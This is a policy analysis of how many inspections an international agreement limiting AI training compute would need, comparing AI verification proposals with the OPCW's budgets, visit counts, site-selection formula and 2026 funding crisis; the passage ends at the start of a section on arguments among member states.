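# How many inspections an AI compute agreement would need, and where to send them

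## What inspectors of AI compute would check, and how inspection effort is measured

On-site inspection is a way to check whether states keep to an international agreement. Inspectors from an international body or another state enter a facility, examine its equipment and records, and compare them with what the host state has reported. States have used such inspections for decades to verify limits on nuclear and chemical weapons, and some researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that developing the most advanced AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, an industrial operation that outsiders could in principle visit and measure.

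No agreement in force provides for inspecting AI facilities, so everything written about AI inspection is proposal, estimate or calculation. President Trump announced "joint guardrails" in November 2026 after meeting President Xi Jinping of China, but without details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An inspectorate (the body that sends the inspectors) would need to know how many visits to make, which sites to visit, and what the work would cost. The answers depend on what inspectors can learn by visiting a data centre.

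### Chips, data centres and training runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the bulk arithmetic that AI systems need, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Accelerators sit in servers, which are stacked in racks, tall metal cabinets with shared power, cooling and network cabling. One common Nvidia design puts 72 accelerators in a rack. Rows of racks fill a data centre, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as a building, or part of one, that primarily houses computer systems. Only a small fraction of the world's data centres are likely to hold AI chips. An inspectorate's unit is the site, a single physical location with accelerators in it. The operator, the company that runs the site, often rents the computing to a tenant, the developer that builds the AI system.

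Sites vary widely in size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts of power, while 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. Baker and colleagues also distinguish a data centre from a cluster, which they define as a set of accelerators under a single controller. A cluster may occupy part of one building or be spread across many sites. The distinction matters because an agreement would limit what a developer does with a cluster, but inspectors visit buildings.

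A training run produces an AI model. Accelerators pass a very large body of data through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numerical settings until it performs well. The same accelerators can then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP. The speed of a chip or site is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

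Outsiders can estimate the total because it is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has had, and for how long, can calculate an upper limit on its training without reading any code. Other ingredients of AI are harder to count. Baker and colleagues note that electricity has many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up very little physical space.

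The inspectors' task depends greatly on the level of the limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The 10,000-chip site in the example would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only about three days to reach 10^24, so under the strictest proposal a violation could begin and end between two monthly visits.

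### What a visit to a declared site can settle

An agreement might have inspectors check that a state's declared chips are where it says they are, that no training run exceeds the limit, and that no undeclared site exists. A visit to a declared site helps much more with some of these checks than with others.

The presence of chips is the easiest thing to check. Wasil and colleagues suggest that each accelerator carry a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the declared inventory. Inspectors would also look for signs of tampering and confirm that the site's total computing speed stays below any agreed limit. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of the expected chips instead of reading every identifier. This shows only that the chips were there on the day of the visit. An operator could move them out the following week, so Scher and Thiergart would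 add security cameras and perimeter controls where routine visits are too infrequent to catch chips being moved.

A visit can only partly establish whether a site is complying with a training limit. The same racks can train a prohibited model or serve customers, and an inspector walking between them has little evidence of which they are doing. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspections would reveal an unauthorised run only if the chips kept some form of activity log, and they list doctoring the logs as one way to evade such a check.

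Scher and Thiergart describe a more demanding procedure, "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors test the register, for instance by rerunning part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) are too few for a violation. Suppose the 10,000-chip site accounts for 95% of its chip-hours in a 30-day month. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours are enough, at the same 40% of peak speed, for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just over half of a 10^24 FLOP limit, so the site passes, but two such sites that pooled their unexplained hours would exceed the limit.

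Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could pool their chips for one large run, so inspectors would have to add up records across sites before clearing any one of them. They also call the trusted computers needed to rerun jobs "a tall order". Until such computers exist, inspectors could be much more confident about what hardware a site has than about how it is used.

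Visits to declared sites cannot establish that no undeclared site exists, because the state chose which sites to list. At most, they can show that chips on the inventory are missing and so must be somewhere else. Other evidence about hidden sites has to come from satellite images, electricity records, chip sales or informants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that analysts could find most facilities of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. They do not rule out that a state actively concealing its work could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than search for secret buildings.

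Baker and colleagues argue that a state intent on cheating will take whichever route carries the lowest risk of discovery, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden sites would come to light, the state would use a hidden site, and extra visits to declared sites would not raise its 30% risk of discovery. Baker and colleagues qualify this by noting that a cheat might spread small violations over several routes, and that the safest route might also be expensive. The expense seems the more important qualification here, because thorough inspection of declared sites would at least force a violator to pay for a secret site with its own building, power supply and stock of untracked chips.

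### Routine inspection, challenge inspection and continuous monitoring

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site that requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection is one that a state requests because it suspects a violation, at either a declared or an undeclared site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to declared sites, including about 200 a year in the chemical industry, and any member state can request a short-notice challenge inspection of another member. For AI, a challenge inspection would let inspectors into a suspected secret data centre, provided someone already had an idea of where to look.

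Under continuous monitoring, inspectors or instruments stay at a site all the time. Wasil and colleagues cite two nuclear arms control treaties. START I, between the United States and the Soviet Union, provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities. Its successor, New START, relied instead on up to 18 inspections a year by each side.

Of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. Some proposals go well beyond occasional visits. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require states to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared cluster above a set size.

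Ordinary visits are attractive mainly because an inspectorate could begin them soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and subject to gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. The technical alternatives are less mature. Baker and colleagues expect monitoring features inside chips, and devices attached to chips, to remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress.

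Routine and challenge inspections also work in sequence. On a routine visit, inspectors may find something odd that doesn't prove a violation, such as a gap in the logs or a rack that doesn't match the inventory. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and possibly ending with a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

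### Inspection rate, coverage and detection probability

Three measures describe inspection effort and its results. The inspection rate is the average number of visits a site receives in a year. Coverage is the share of sites visited at least once that year. Detection probability is the chance that inspectors find a violation, given the visits they make and what they check on each.

The same inspection rate can produce very different coverage. If inspectors make 50 visits a year to 100 declared sites, the rate is 0.5 visits per site per year. If every visit goes to a different site, coverage is 50%. If inspectors visit each of the ten largest sites five times, coverage falls to 10%, though the rate and probably the budget are the same. If they pick a site at random for each visit, with repeats allowed, they reach about 39% of the sites on average.

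Neither figure measures the probability that a single visit to a violating site uncovers the violation, usually written d. If inspectors visit a random half of all sites once a year and d = 0.5, a violating site has a 25% chance of being discovered that year, which is the 50% chance of a visit multiplied by the 50% chance that the visit uncovers the violation.

Repeated visits to the same site raise the odds according to a simple rule. One visit misses the violation with probability 1 − d. If the visits are independent, k of them all miss it with probability (1 − d)^k, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

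detection probability = 1 − (1 − d)^k

With d = 0.5, one visit gives a 50% chance of detection, three visits give 87.5% and five give about 97%. Each additional visit adds less than the one before. The table compares these results with those for a weaker and a stronger check.

| Chance of detection on each visit (d) | 1 visit | 3 visits | 5 visits | Visits needed for at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
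| 0.2 | 20% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87.5% | 96.9% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |

An inspectorate that raised d from 0.2 to 0.5 by improving its checks could reach the same 95% with five visits instead of 14. Spending on better logs or sampling may therefore improve detection more than spending on travel.

The formula assumes that visits are independent, and a competent violator will try to make that assumption false. Suppose d is 0.5 because inspectors always detect half of the possible ways of hiding a violation and never detect the other half. A site that uses one of the undetectable ways will escape every visit, so the detection probability stays at 50% however often the inspectors return. More visits help when each has a fresh chance of success, for example because inspectors draw a new random sample of chips every time. To detect violations that their current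 method always misses, inspectors have to use a different method.

Timing also matters, because a violation has to be under way during the visit or leave a trace. If the three-day training run described earlier left no trace, an inspector who came on one random day of the year would have less than a 1% chance of arriving while it was running, and twelve such visits would raise that chance to only about 9%. If the run were recorded in a log that the operator could not alter, one visit at the end of the year might be enough.

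## The OPCW's annual limit on industry inspections

The OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 member states, is the existing inspectorate whose work most resembles what an AI agreement would need. Most chemical plants, like most data centres, are ordinary businesses, but some could make a banned product with equipment they already have. The OPCW cannot inspect them all, so its members agree on a fixed number of inspections for each year. It made 200 in 2025, across 39 states, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

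### How members set the yearly number

Article VI of the Convention covers the chemical activities that the treaty permits, so the OPCW calls its industry visits Article VI inspections. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay, 2015) describes the yearly sequence. States declare their plants, and those above a verification threshold become "inspectable", which means only that inspectors may visit them. The Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, then approves a budget that fixes the number of Article VI inspections. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, plans and carries out that number of inspections.

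The number therefore comes from a budget negotiation. In 2011 the Executive Council, a smaller governing body of elected members, adopted guidelines for inspections, which Gülay summarises. Plants that have never had a visit should take priority. No state should go much longer than eight years between inspections. At least 50%, and if possible 60%, of the states with inspectable plants should receive a visit each year. These guidelines spread visits fairly among states but do not set a target for the chance of catching a violation.

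Even the guideline on states has become hard to meet. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022) counted 79 states with at least one inspectable facility. If that count still held in 2025, the 39 states visited that year were 49% of the total, just below the guideline's minimum.

The treaty's rules for visits depend on what a plant makes. The Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules:

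- Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons, such as the nerve agent VX, and some of their immediate ingredients. States may make only small amounts, for example for medical research or to test protective equipment. The number and length of visits depend on the risk that each facility presents.
- Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest quantities. Every plant above the threshold is due an initial inspection, and the OPCW's assessment of its risk then governs how often inspectors return.
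- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics. The treaty sets no minimum frequency for visits.

The fourth class consists of "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that appear on none of the schedules. The treaty sets no minimum inspection frequency for these either. The OPCW chooses which Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs to inspect by a weighted random draw, within a yearly limit on the inspections each state must accept.

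### The number of visits since 2015

Gülay's figures show how the OPCW divided its 241 visits in 2015. The table lists them beside the visits it made in 2025.

| Class | Visits budgeted for 2015 | Visits made in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 49 | +7 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 10 | −9 |
| OCPF | 169 | 130 | −39 |
| Total | 241 | 200 | −41 |

The whole reduction fell on Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs, while Schedule 2 plants received more visits than before. An inspectorate that can make fewer visits can keep up inspections of its highest-risk classes this way, but sites in the largest class then wait longer to be inspected.

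The pandemic had caused a much deeper fall. According to the OPCW's 2022 report, inspectors made 55 of the 169 OCPF visits budgeted for 2020 (33%) and 38 of the 162 budgeted for 2021 (23%). The 2021 plan included some of the plants missed in 2020. Over the two years, the OPCW fell 238 visits short, almost two years of OCPF visits at the 2025 rate.

The number of inspections has recovered slowly. The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 Article VI inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) objected to the lower figure, arguing that the OPCW had carried out 241 inspections a year until a few years earlier, so returning to 241 would restore the previous level rather than raise it. India also said that 241 would uphold the Conference's 2023 budget decision, although the Director-General described 200 as the mandated target for 2025.

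India's main argument was about money. In a statement to the Executive Council before the budget decision, India maintained that the OPCW could pay for 241 visits without increasing its total budget. It suggested that the OPCW draw on its 2024 surplus if funds ran short in 2027. That surplus consists largely of dues that members paid too late for the OPCW to spend in the intended year.

The Director-General, however, described obstacles that a larger budget would only partly remove. In March 2026 he told the Council that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several states might prevent the OPCW from completing even the 210 visits planned for that year. Inspectors had nonetheless made 45 visits by 10 March, slightly more than an even pace through the year would require.

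### How long a plant waits for a visit

The average interval between visits follows from a simple division:

average interval in years = number of inspectable sites ÷ visits per year

Gülay counted 4,278 inspectable OCPFs for 2015. At the 169 visits budgeted that year, inspecting every plant once would have taken about 25 years. At the 130 visits made in 2025, it would take about 33 years, assuming the number of plants has not changed much. At the 2021 pace, it would have taken more than a century.

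A Schedule 2 plant waits far less than the OCPF average of 33 years, because there are only hundreds of Schedule 2 plants and they get 49 inspections a year. If there were 200, each would be inspected about once every four years. There would have to be about 1,600 for their average wait to reach 33 years. Schedule 3 plants get only ten inspections a year, so their average wait is longer than an OCPF's if there are more than about 330 of them, even though their chemicals are listed as potential weapons and an OCPF's are not.

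These averages slightly overstate how rarely inspectors visit some plants. A site may fall into more than one class because it makes both scheduled and unscheduled chemicals. Gülay explains that when inspectors have already visited such a site under one set of rules, the OPCW treats it as inspected in the random draw for Schedule 3 plants or OCPFs, to avoid a second visit to a place its inspectors already know.

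A plant may also wait longer than the 33-year average for a visit. If every OCPF had the same chance of selection each year (130 in 4,278, or about 3%), a given plant would have a 73% chance of going ten years without a visit and a 46% chance of going 25 years. The actual chances are less even, because the OPCW favours plants it considers more relevant to the treaty and those it has never visited.

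The preference for uninspected plants lengthens the wait for a second visit. Of the 169 OCPF visits planned for 2015, 135 were first inspections and 34 were repeats. If inspectors had already visited half of the 4,278 plants, they would need about 63 years to return to that half at 34 repeat visits a year. Some states have still complained that inspectors return to certain plants too often. In 2019 the OPCW changed its selection method to make it less likely that a plant would be inspected again soon after its first visit.

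The yearly chance of a visit matters more to someone planning a violation than the average interval between visits. If a prohibited activity lasted one year at an average OCPF, routine inspection would have at most about a 3% chance of discovering it, because that is the chance of a visit. Restoring the total to 241 and giving all 41 extra visits to OCPFs would raise this to 4%. Routine visits on this scale can encourage companies and governments to keep their declarations accurate, but they are a weak deterrent to anyone who expects to finish a violation quickly.

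### What inspectors do at a plant

The Convention's annex on verification sets the notice period and maximum length of a visit. For a Schedule 2 plant, the OPCW must give the host state at least 48 hours' notice before its team reaches the site, and the team may stay for up to 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 plant or an OCPF, the minimum notice is 120 hours and the visit lasts at most 24 hours. The two sides can agree to extend either kind of visit.

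When the inspectors arrive, the plant's staff brief them for no more than three hours on its layout, activities and safety rules. The team then walks through the plant and compares what it sees with the declaration. Reactors, pipework, storage tanks and waste treatment give some indication of what a plant can make. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors also check that the declared quantities are right and that none of the chemical has gone to a prohibited use. In all of these classes, they look for signs that the plant is making Schedule 1 chemicals and can take samples to test for them.

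Inspectors spend less time at Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs, and they also have less access there. They can see records only if the host state agrees that the records would help. Before leaving, the team goes over its preliminary findings with the plant's staff and officials of the host state. The state can later add its comments to the final report.

Five days' notice would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement. An operator could finish the three-day training run described earlier and delete the files before the inspectors arrived. A chemical plant is harder to clean, because toxic chemicals leave residues. At one undeclared location in Syria, a sample taken in August 2025, eight months after the fall of the government that had run the weapons programme, tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. An AI inspectorate would need either much shorter notice or records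 that an operator could not erase.

The Director-General's report on the 200 industry visits of 2025 said that the OPCW had met its target, and mentioned no violation. The lack of reported violations is only weak evidence that the industry as a whole complied, because the 130 OCPF visits covered about 3% of the plants in that class. The report also shows that the OPCW measures its success in this area by the number of visits it completes.

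Syria is the clearest example of what an inspectorate that works from declarations can miss. The country joined the Convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. Yet President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons in his fight to stay in power (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). OPCW staff had identified 26 gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declarations since 2014, and had resolved only seven by March 2026. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Inspectors obtained much of the new information after Assad fell, when they could interview his former weapons experts and collect thousands of pages of documents.

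Even with a specific tip and a cooperative government, inspectors did not always get the evidence. In August 2025 some of those experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but security problems delayed its visit until late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard. Inspectors found only parts that might have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

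### What a visit costs

The OPCW's 2026 budget allocates €33,240,878 to verification, or about €158,000 for each of the 210 industry inspections. This is an upper bound on its verification spending per industry inspection, because the same money pays for other work. In the five months to March 2026, for instance, inspectors made seven visits to check weapons that Japan had abandoned in China, examined old munitions in four other countries, and visited former weapons plants in Russia and Iraq.

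The estimate falls if it counts only the money for inspections. In its draft revised budget for 2025, the OPCW (2024) split the verification money into about €10.7 million for a verification programme and €23.1 million for an inspections programme. The staff who select plants for inspection belong to the OPCW's Verification Division, so the inspections programme is the closer match to the cost of fieldwork. Dividing its budget by the 200 industry visits of 2025 gives about €116,000 per visit. This is probably still too high, since the programme also covers visits to weapons sites.

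Adding visits to an existing programme appears to cost much less. Between 2026 and 2027, the approved number of industry inspections rises by 31 and the verification budget rises by €963,235, or about €31,000 per extra visit. This figure is very approximate because inflation and changes in other verification work also affect the budget. It still supports India's claim that 241 visits were affordable, and the OPCW's total budget is slightly smaller for 2027 than for 2026.

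The gap between €31,000 and €158,000 exists largely because an inspectorate has to pay for trained staff, equipment and laboratories however many visits it makes. In the same five months, 53 OPCW inspectors spent a total of 984 days in training, or almost 19 days each.

To inspect every OCPF once in five years, the OPCW would need about 856 visits a year, 726 more than it made in 2025. At the additional cost of €31,000 per visit, the extra visits would add about €23 million to its annual costs. At the average cost of €116,000, they would add about €84 million, slightly more than the organisation's entire budget. The lower estimate is surely too low, because such a large increase would require many more inspectors.

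All these figures leave out most headquarters costs. Another €47.5 million of the 2026 budget goes to administration, international cooperation and other work. A new AI inspectorate would have to pay for its own management, security and legal staff, so its total spending per visit could exceed €158,000.

### The funding crisis of November 2026

The OPCW's ability to carry out the approved number of visits depends on members paying for them. On 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributed the shortfall largely to missing payments from the United States. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* cites Koblentz as saying that the United States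 had paid 20% of its €17 million contribution for 2026 by October.

Assuming the United States paid nothing more before the Conference, it owed about €13.6 million, roughly two thirds of the gap. A year earlier, 32 states had been in arrears, and the OPCW had drawn €3 million from its reserve during 2025 to cover late contributions. By November 2026 it had exhausted an €8 million reserve, so it could no longer borrow from its savings while it waited for its largest contributor to pay.

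Dallafior responded by asking every division of the Secretariat to stop operational activities from December 1 in order to review plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. Her email to staff mentioned training for member states and deployments to Syria. Neither TASS nor The Times of Israel specifically mentions industry inspections, but an instruction to every division seems to include them.

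The OPCW made about four industry visits a week in the last quarter of 2025, so a halt in December 2026 would probably remove only 12 to 18 of that year's 210 inspections. According to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*, Dallafior warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January 2027 unless the arrears were paid very soon. Three months without industry inspections would remove about 60 of the 241 planned for 2027.

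An AI inspectorate that depended on yearly contributions would be open to the same pressure. A large contributor could reduce the number of visits by paying late, without voting against inspections or refusing inspectors entry. The risk would be greater if that contributor also hosted many of the sites. Members could lower this risk by paying several years' contributions in advance, or by building a reserve larger than the biggest contributor's annual share. The OPCW's €8 million reserve was less than half of what the United States owed for one year.

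The plan for 241 inspections in 2027 was still in place when the Conference met. The 2025 decision had approved the number but made the funding preliminary, subject to a review of the OPCW's finances in 2026. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the British government's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, said that the Executive Council had unanimously supported the revised budget for 2027, and welcomed its "return to 241 Article VI inspections". The Conference still had to make the final decision. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that the Conference was due to discuss the changes on the afternoon of 23 November, a few hours after Dallafior had described the missing quarter of that year's budget.

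## The OPCW dispute over which plants to inspect

Once the number of inspections is approved, the OPCW still has to choose which plants to inspect. Its members have never agreed on a permanent rule for choosing among OCPFs, which receive most of the visits. The OPCW used a temporary method from 2008 to 2011 and has used a revised version since 2012. Members disagree about whether to send inspectors where the risk seems greatest or to as many states as possible, and an AI inspectorate would face the same choice.

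### What the treaty requires

Under Part IX of the Convention's Verification Annex, the weights in the random draw for OCPFs should reflect a fair geographical spread, the information the Secretariat holds about each plant, and proposals from member states. In practice, the Secretariat uses its information to judge how relevant a plant is to the treaty.

The negotiators left members to agree later on how states' proposals would count in selecting plants, and members have not done so. They would have to decide whether a state could propose plants in other countries, how many it could propose, and how much a proposal would raise a plant's chance of selection. Proposing a foreign plant for inspection comes close to accusing its government, and a state could use proposals to burden a rival's companies.

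When OCPF inspections began in 2000, the OPCW selected a state first and then a plant within it. Every state had the same chance of selection, according to Gülay, so the only plant in one country was as likely to be selected as 1,000 plants in another country combined. In 2007 the Director-General introduced a method, known by its document number S/641, that selected plants directly, taking account of how many each state had and how relevant they were.

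A 2008 conference reviewing the treaty noted that directing OCPF inspections towards more relevant plants would be desirable, and the Executive Council recognised the same need in 2010. Two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib and Pieter de Savornin Lohman, then led consultations among members. In June 2011 they recommended that the Director-General improve the targeting without asking states to declare anything more. He set out the revised method, S/962, in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011).

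The Director-General described both methods as interim measures, to be used until members agreed on a definitive one. Neither could be definitive under the treaty because neither gave any weight to states' proposals. The OPCW was still calling S/962 an interim measure in March 2023, almost 16 years after it introduced the first interim method.

### How the OPCW scores a plant

The OPCW begins by calculating a relevance score, called A15, for each OCPF. A single OCPF site may contain several production units, and the formula counts them:

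A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Input | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Production units making unlisted organic chemicals | The number of units |
| M | Yearly production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, 1 for less or more |
| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 7 if at least one unit makes them, otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | Years since the visit divided by 10, or 1 if there was none in the past 10 years |

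P has a large effect because many chemical weapons contain these elements. Sarin, for example, contains phosphorus and fluorine. M is highest for medium-sized producers, probably because the largest plants tend to make one product continuously and are harder to convert. The OPCW revised the values of G in 2011 so that plants' scores would better match the relevance inspectors had found on earlier visits.

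A site scores 1 if it has one unit that makes 500 tonnes a year of a chemical in the lowest product group, with none of the three elements. A site scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176 if it has four units, makes 5,000 tonnes a year, has a product in the highest group and has at least one unit using those elements. The OPCW counts scores of 100 or more as high relevance and scores below 10 as low. A site with one unit can reach 100 only if M, G and P all have their highest values.

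All the inputs except the date of the last inspection come from the state's own declaration. A plant that declares 900 tonnes instead of 1,100 cuts its score by two thirds. The score measures what a plant could probably make, not how likely its owners or government are to break the treaty.

### How the draw works

The OPCW next ranks each state's uninspected OCPFs by score, and puts the top third in pool A, the middle third in pool B and the bottom third in pool C. It then combines all the states' A pools into one, and likewise their B and C pools. Plants that inspectors have already visited go into a separate pool D.

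Because the OPCW ranks plants within each state, pool A includes some low-scoring plants from states that have nothing more relevant. A highly relevant plant can end up in pool B if its state has many others that score higher. Rounding also puts a state's only uninspected plant in pool B, however high its score, because one third of a plant rounds down to zero for pool A and up to one for pool B.

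Each year the Director-General reserves a share of the visits for pool D, which covers repeat visits. That share was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and had reached 20% by 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C, so when 20% is reserved, pool A receives 68% of all OCPF visits. The OPCW includes pools B and C to balance targeting against deterrence, since routine inspections would not deter violations at a plant that could never be drawn.

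Within each pool, the OPCW calculates a plant's chance of selection from two sets of points, one for geography and one for relevance. For geography, each state receives one plus half the square root of its number of plants in the pool, divided equally among those plants. For relevance, each state receives one plus half the square root of its plants' combined A15 scores, divided among them in proportion to their individual scores. The OPCW converts each set of points into percentages and averages the two.

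An invented pool with only two states shows how strongly the square roots favour plants in small industries.

| | Large industry | Small industry |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the pool | 100 | 4 |
| Average A15 score | 100 | 4 |
| Geographical points | 6 | 2 |
| Relevance points | 51 | 3 |
| State's chance in each draw | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Average plant's chance in each draw | 0.85% | 3.8% |

The large state has 25 times as many plants but gets only about five and a half times as many visits. An average plant in the small state is more than four times as likely to be selected as an average plant in the large one, although its score is one twenty-fifth as high. Even a plant scoring 200 in the large state has only about a 1.3% chance of selection in each draw, roughly a third of the chance for a plant scoring 4 in the small state.

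Before the official draw, staff check the declarations, run several simulations and freeze the data. The Director-General then runs the selection program himself, according to Gülay.

Until 2019, a recent inspection lowered only the relevance half of a plant's score. A plant inspected a year earlier had that half cut to a tenth but kept its full geographical share. Changes in 2019 made early repeat visits less likely. The average gap before a repeat visit then rose significantly, and the OPCW planned fewer repeats: 34 for 2020, 27 for 2021 and 16 for 2022.

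### The ceiling on visits to each state

Under paragraph 13 of Part IX, a state can receive at most 20 inspections a year at its Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs combined, or three plus 5% of the number of plants it has declared in those two classes, if that is lower. No single plant may receive more than two a year.

| Declared Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs | Maximum visits a year | Maximum as a share of plants |
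|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The limit is 20 visits for any state with 340 or more plants. When the draw selects more plants in a state than its limit allows, the OPCW passes the excess visits to other states in the order of the draw.

In its review of its 2022 plan, the OPCW measured how closely the number of visits to each state followed the number of plants there. It used a correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line. The coefficient was 0.98 for the plants selected in the draw and fell to 0.89 for the inspections that remained after the OPCW applied the ceiling.

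The ceiling will matter more as inspectors work through the uninspected plants. About three quarters of the 79 states with inspectable plants had few or no uninspected OCPFs left in 2022, and the OPCW expected another 15 states to reach that point within a few years. Only four or five states would then have many left. At 20 visits each, the most allowed, those states together could receive no more than 100 first inspections a year, whatever the OPCW's budget. At the 2025 rate of 130 OCPF visits, at least 30 a year would have to be repeat visits.

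In the 2022 plan, the state with the most uninspected plants had up to 350 in each of pools A, B and C, or about 1,050 in all. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need more than 50 years to visit each plant once. The state's backlog also seems to be growing, since in the 2020 plan the OPCW counted up to 309 per pool in a single state, or about 930 in all. Any rise must have come from newly inspectable plants, because visits missed during the pandemic could only have kept the number from falling.

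### How well the method has worked

The OPCW reviews every year whether the method directs visits to relevant plants and reaches enough states. The 2019 figures cover inspections that took place. The figures for later years cover planned inspections, because the pandemic prevented most visits in 2020 and 2021, and because the OPCW based its 2022 review on a selection of 162 plants although it had budgeted for only 110.

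| Year | High-relevance share of OCPFs | High-relevance share of OCPF visits | States with any Article VI inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 41 of 79 (52%) |
| 2020 | 22% | 33% | 49 of 80 (61%) |
| 2021 | 22% | 37% | 44 of 79 (56%) |
| 2022 | 22% | 40% | 42 of 79 (53%) |

Under the 2022 plan, a high-relevance plant was about 2.4 times as likely to receive a visit as any other plant. The OPCW had expected a stronger preference, since its 2011 simulations suggested that 54% of visits would go to high-relevance plants. One reason for the shortfall, given in the OPCW's 2019 review, is that inspectors had already visited many of the most relevant plants, so fewer remained in the pools for first inspections.

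The method reached the preferred level of 60% of states only in 2020. The OPCW had predicted that the 2019 changes would raise the number of states visited, but probably not for long, and by 2022 most of the gain had gone. As the number of states visited fell, the share of visits to high-relevance plants rose. Four years are too few to prove that one aim came at the expense of the other, but a fixed number of visits would produce this pattern.

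Most of the targeting comes from the pools. In the 2022 plan, the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, and about 70% of visits went to pool A. Within a pool, a plant's score made little difference. Plants scoring below 10 made up 14% of pool A but received 25% of its visits, while plants scoring 100 or more made up 37% and received 42%. A low-scoring plant was about 1.6 times as likely to be visited as a high-scoring one. The square roots are the likely cause, since many low-scoring plants in pool A are probably in states with small industries.

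The OPCW has known about this weakness for years. In its review of 2019, it concluded that S/962 only "partially" achieved its goals, and recommended changing the calculation to favour the most relevant plants within each pool. The review of the 2020 plan repeated that advice but concluded that the method met its goals. The reviews of the next two plans reported the same weakness but left out the advice.

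The square roots and the ceiling shift visits from Asia to regions with few plants. In the 2022 plan, Asian states had 59% of inspectable OCPFs and 51% of the visits. Western Europe and the states grouped with it had 31% of the plants and 32% of the visits. Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean together had 9% of the plants but 16% of the visits. In the 2021 plan, Asia had the same share of plants but only 47% of the visits.

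### The case for each way of sharing out visits

Members discuss site selection mainly in the Industry Cluster, the OPCW's informal consultations on chemical industry matters. The OPCW's public reviews attribute concerns to "some States Parties" without naming them, so the arguments are easier to identify than the governments making them.

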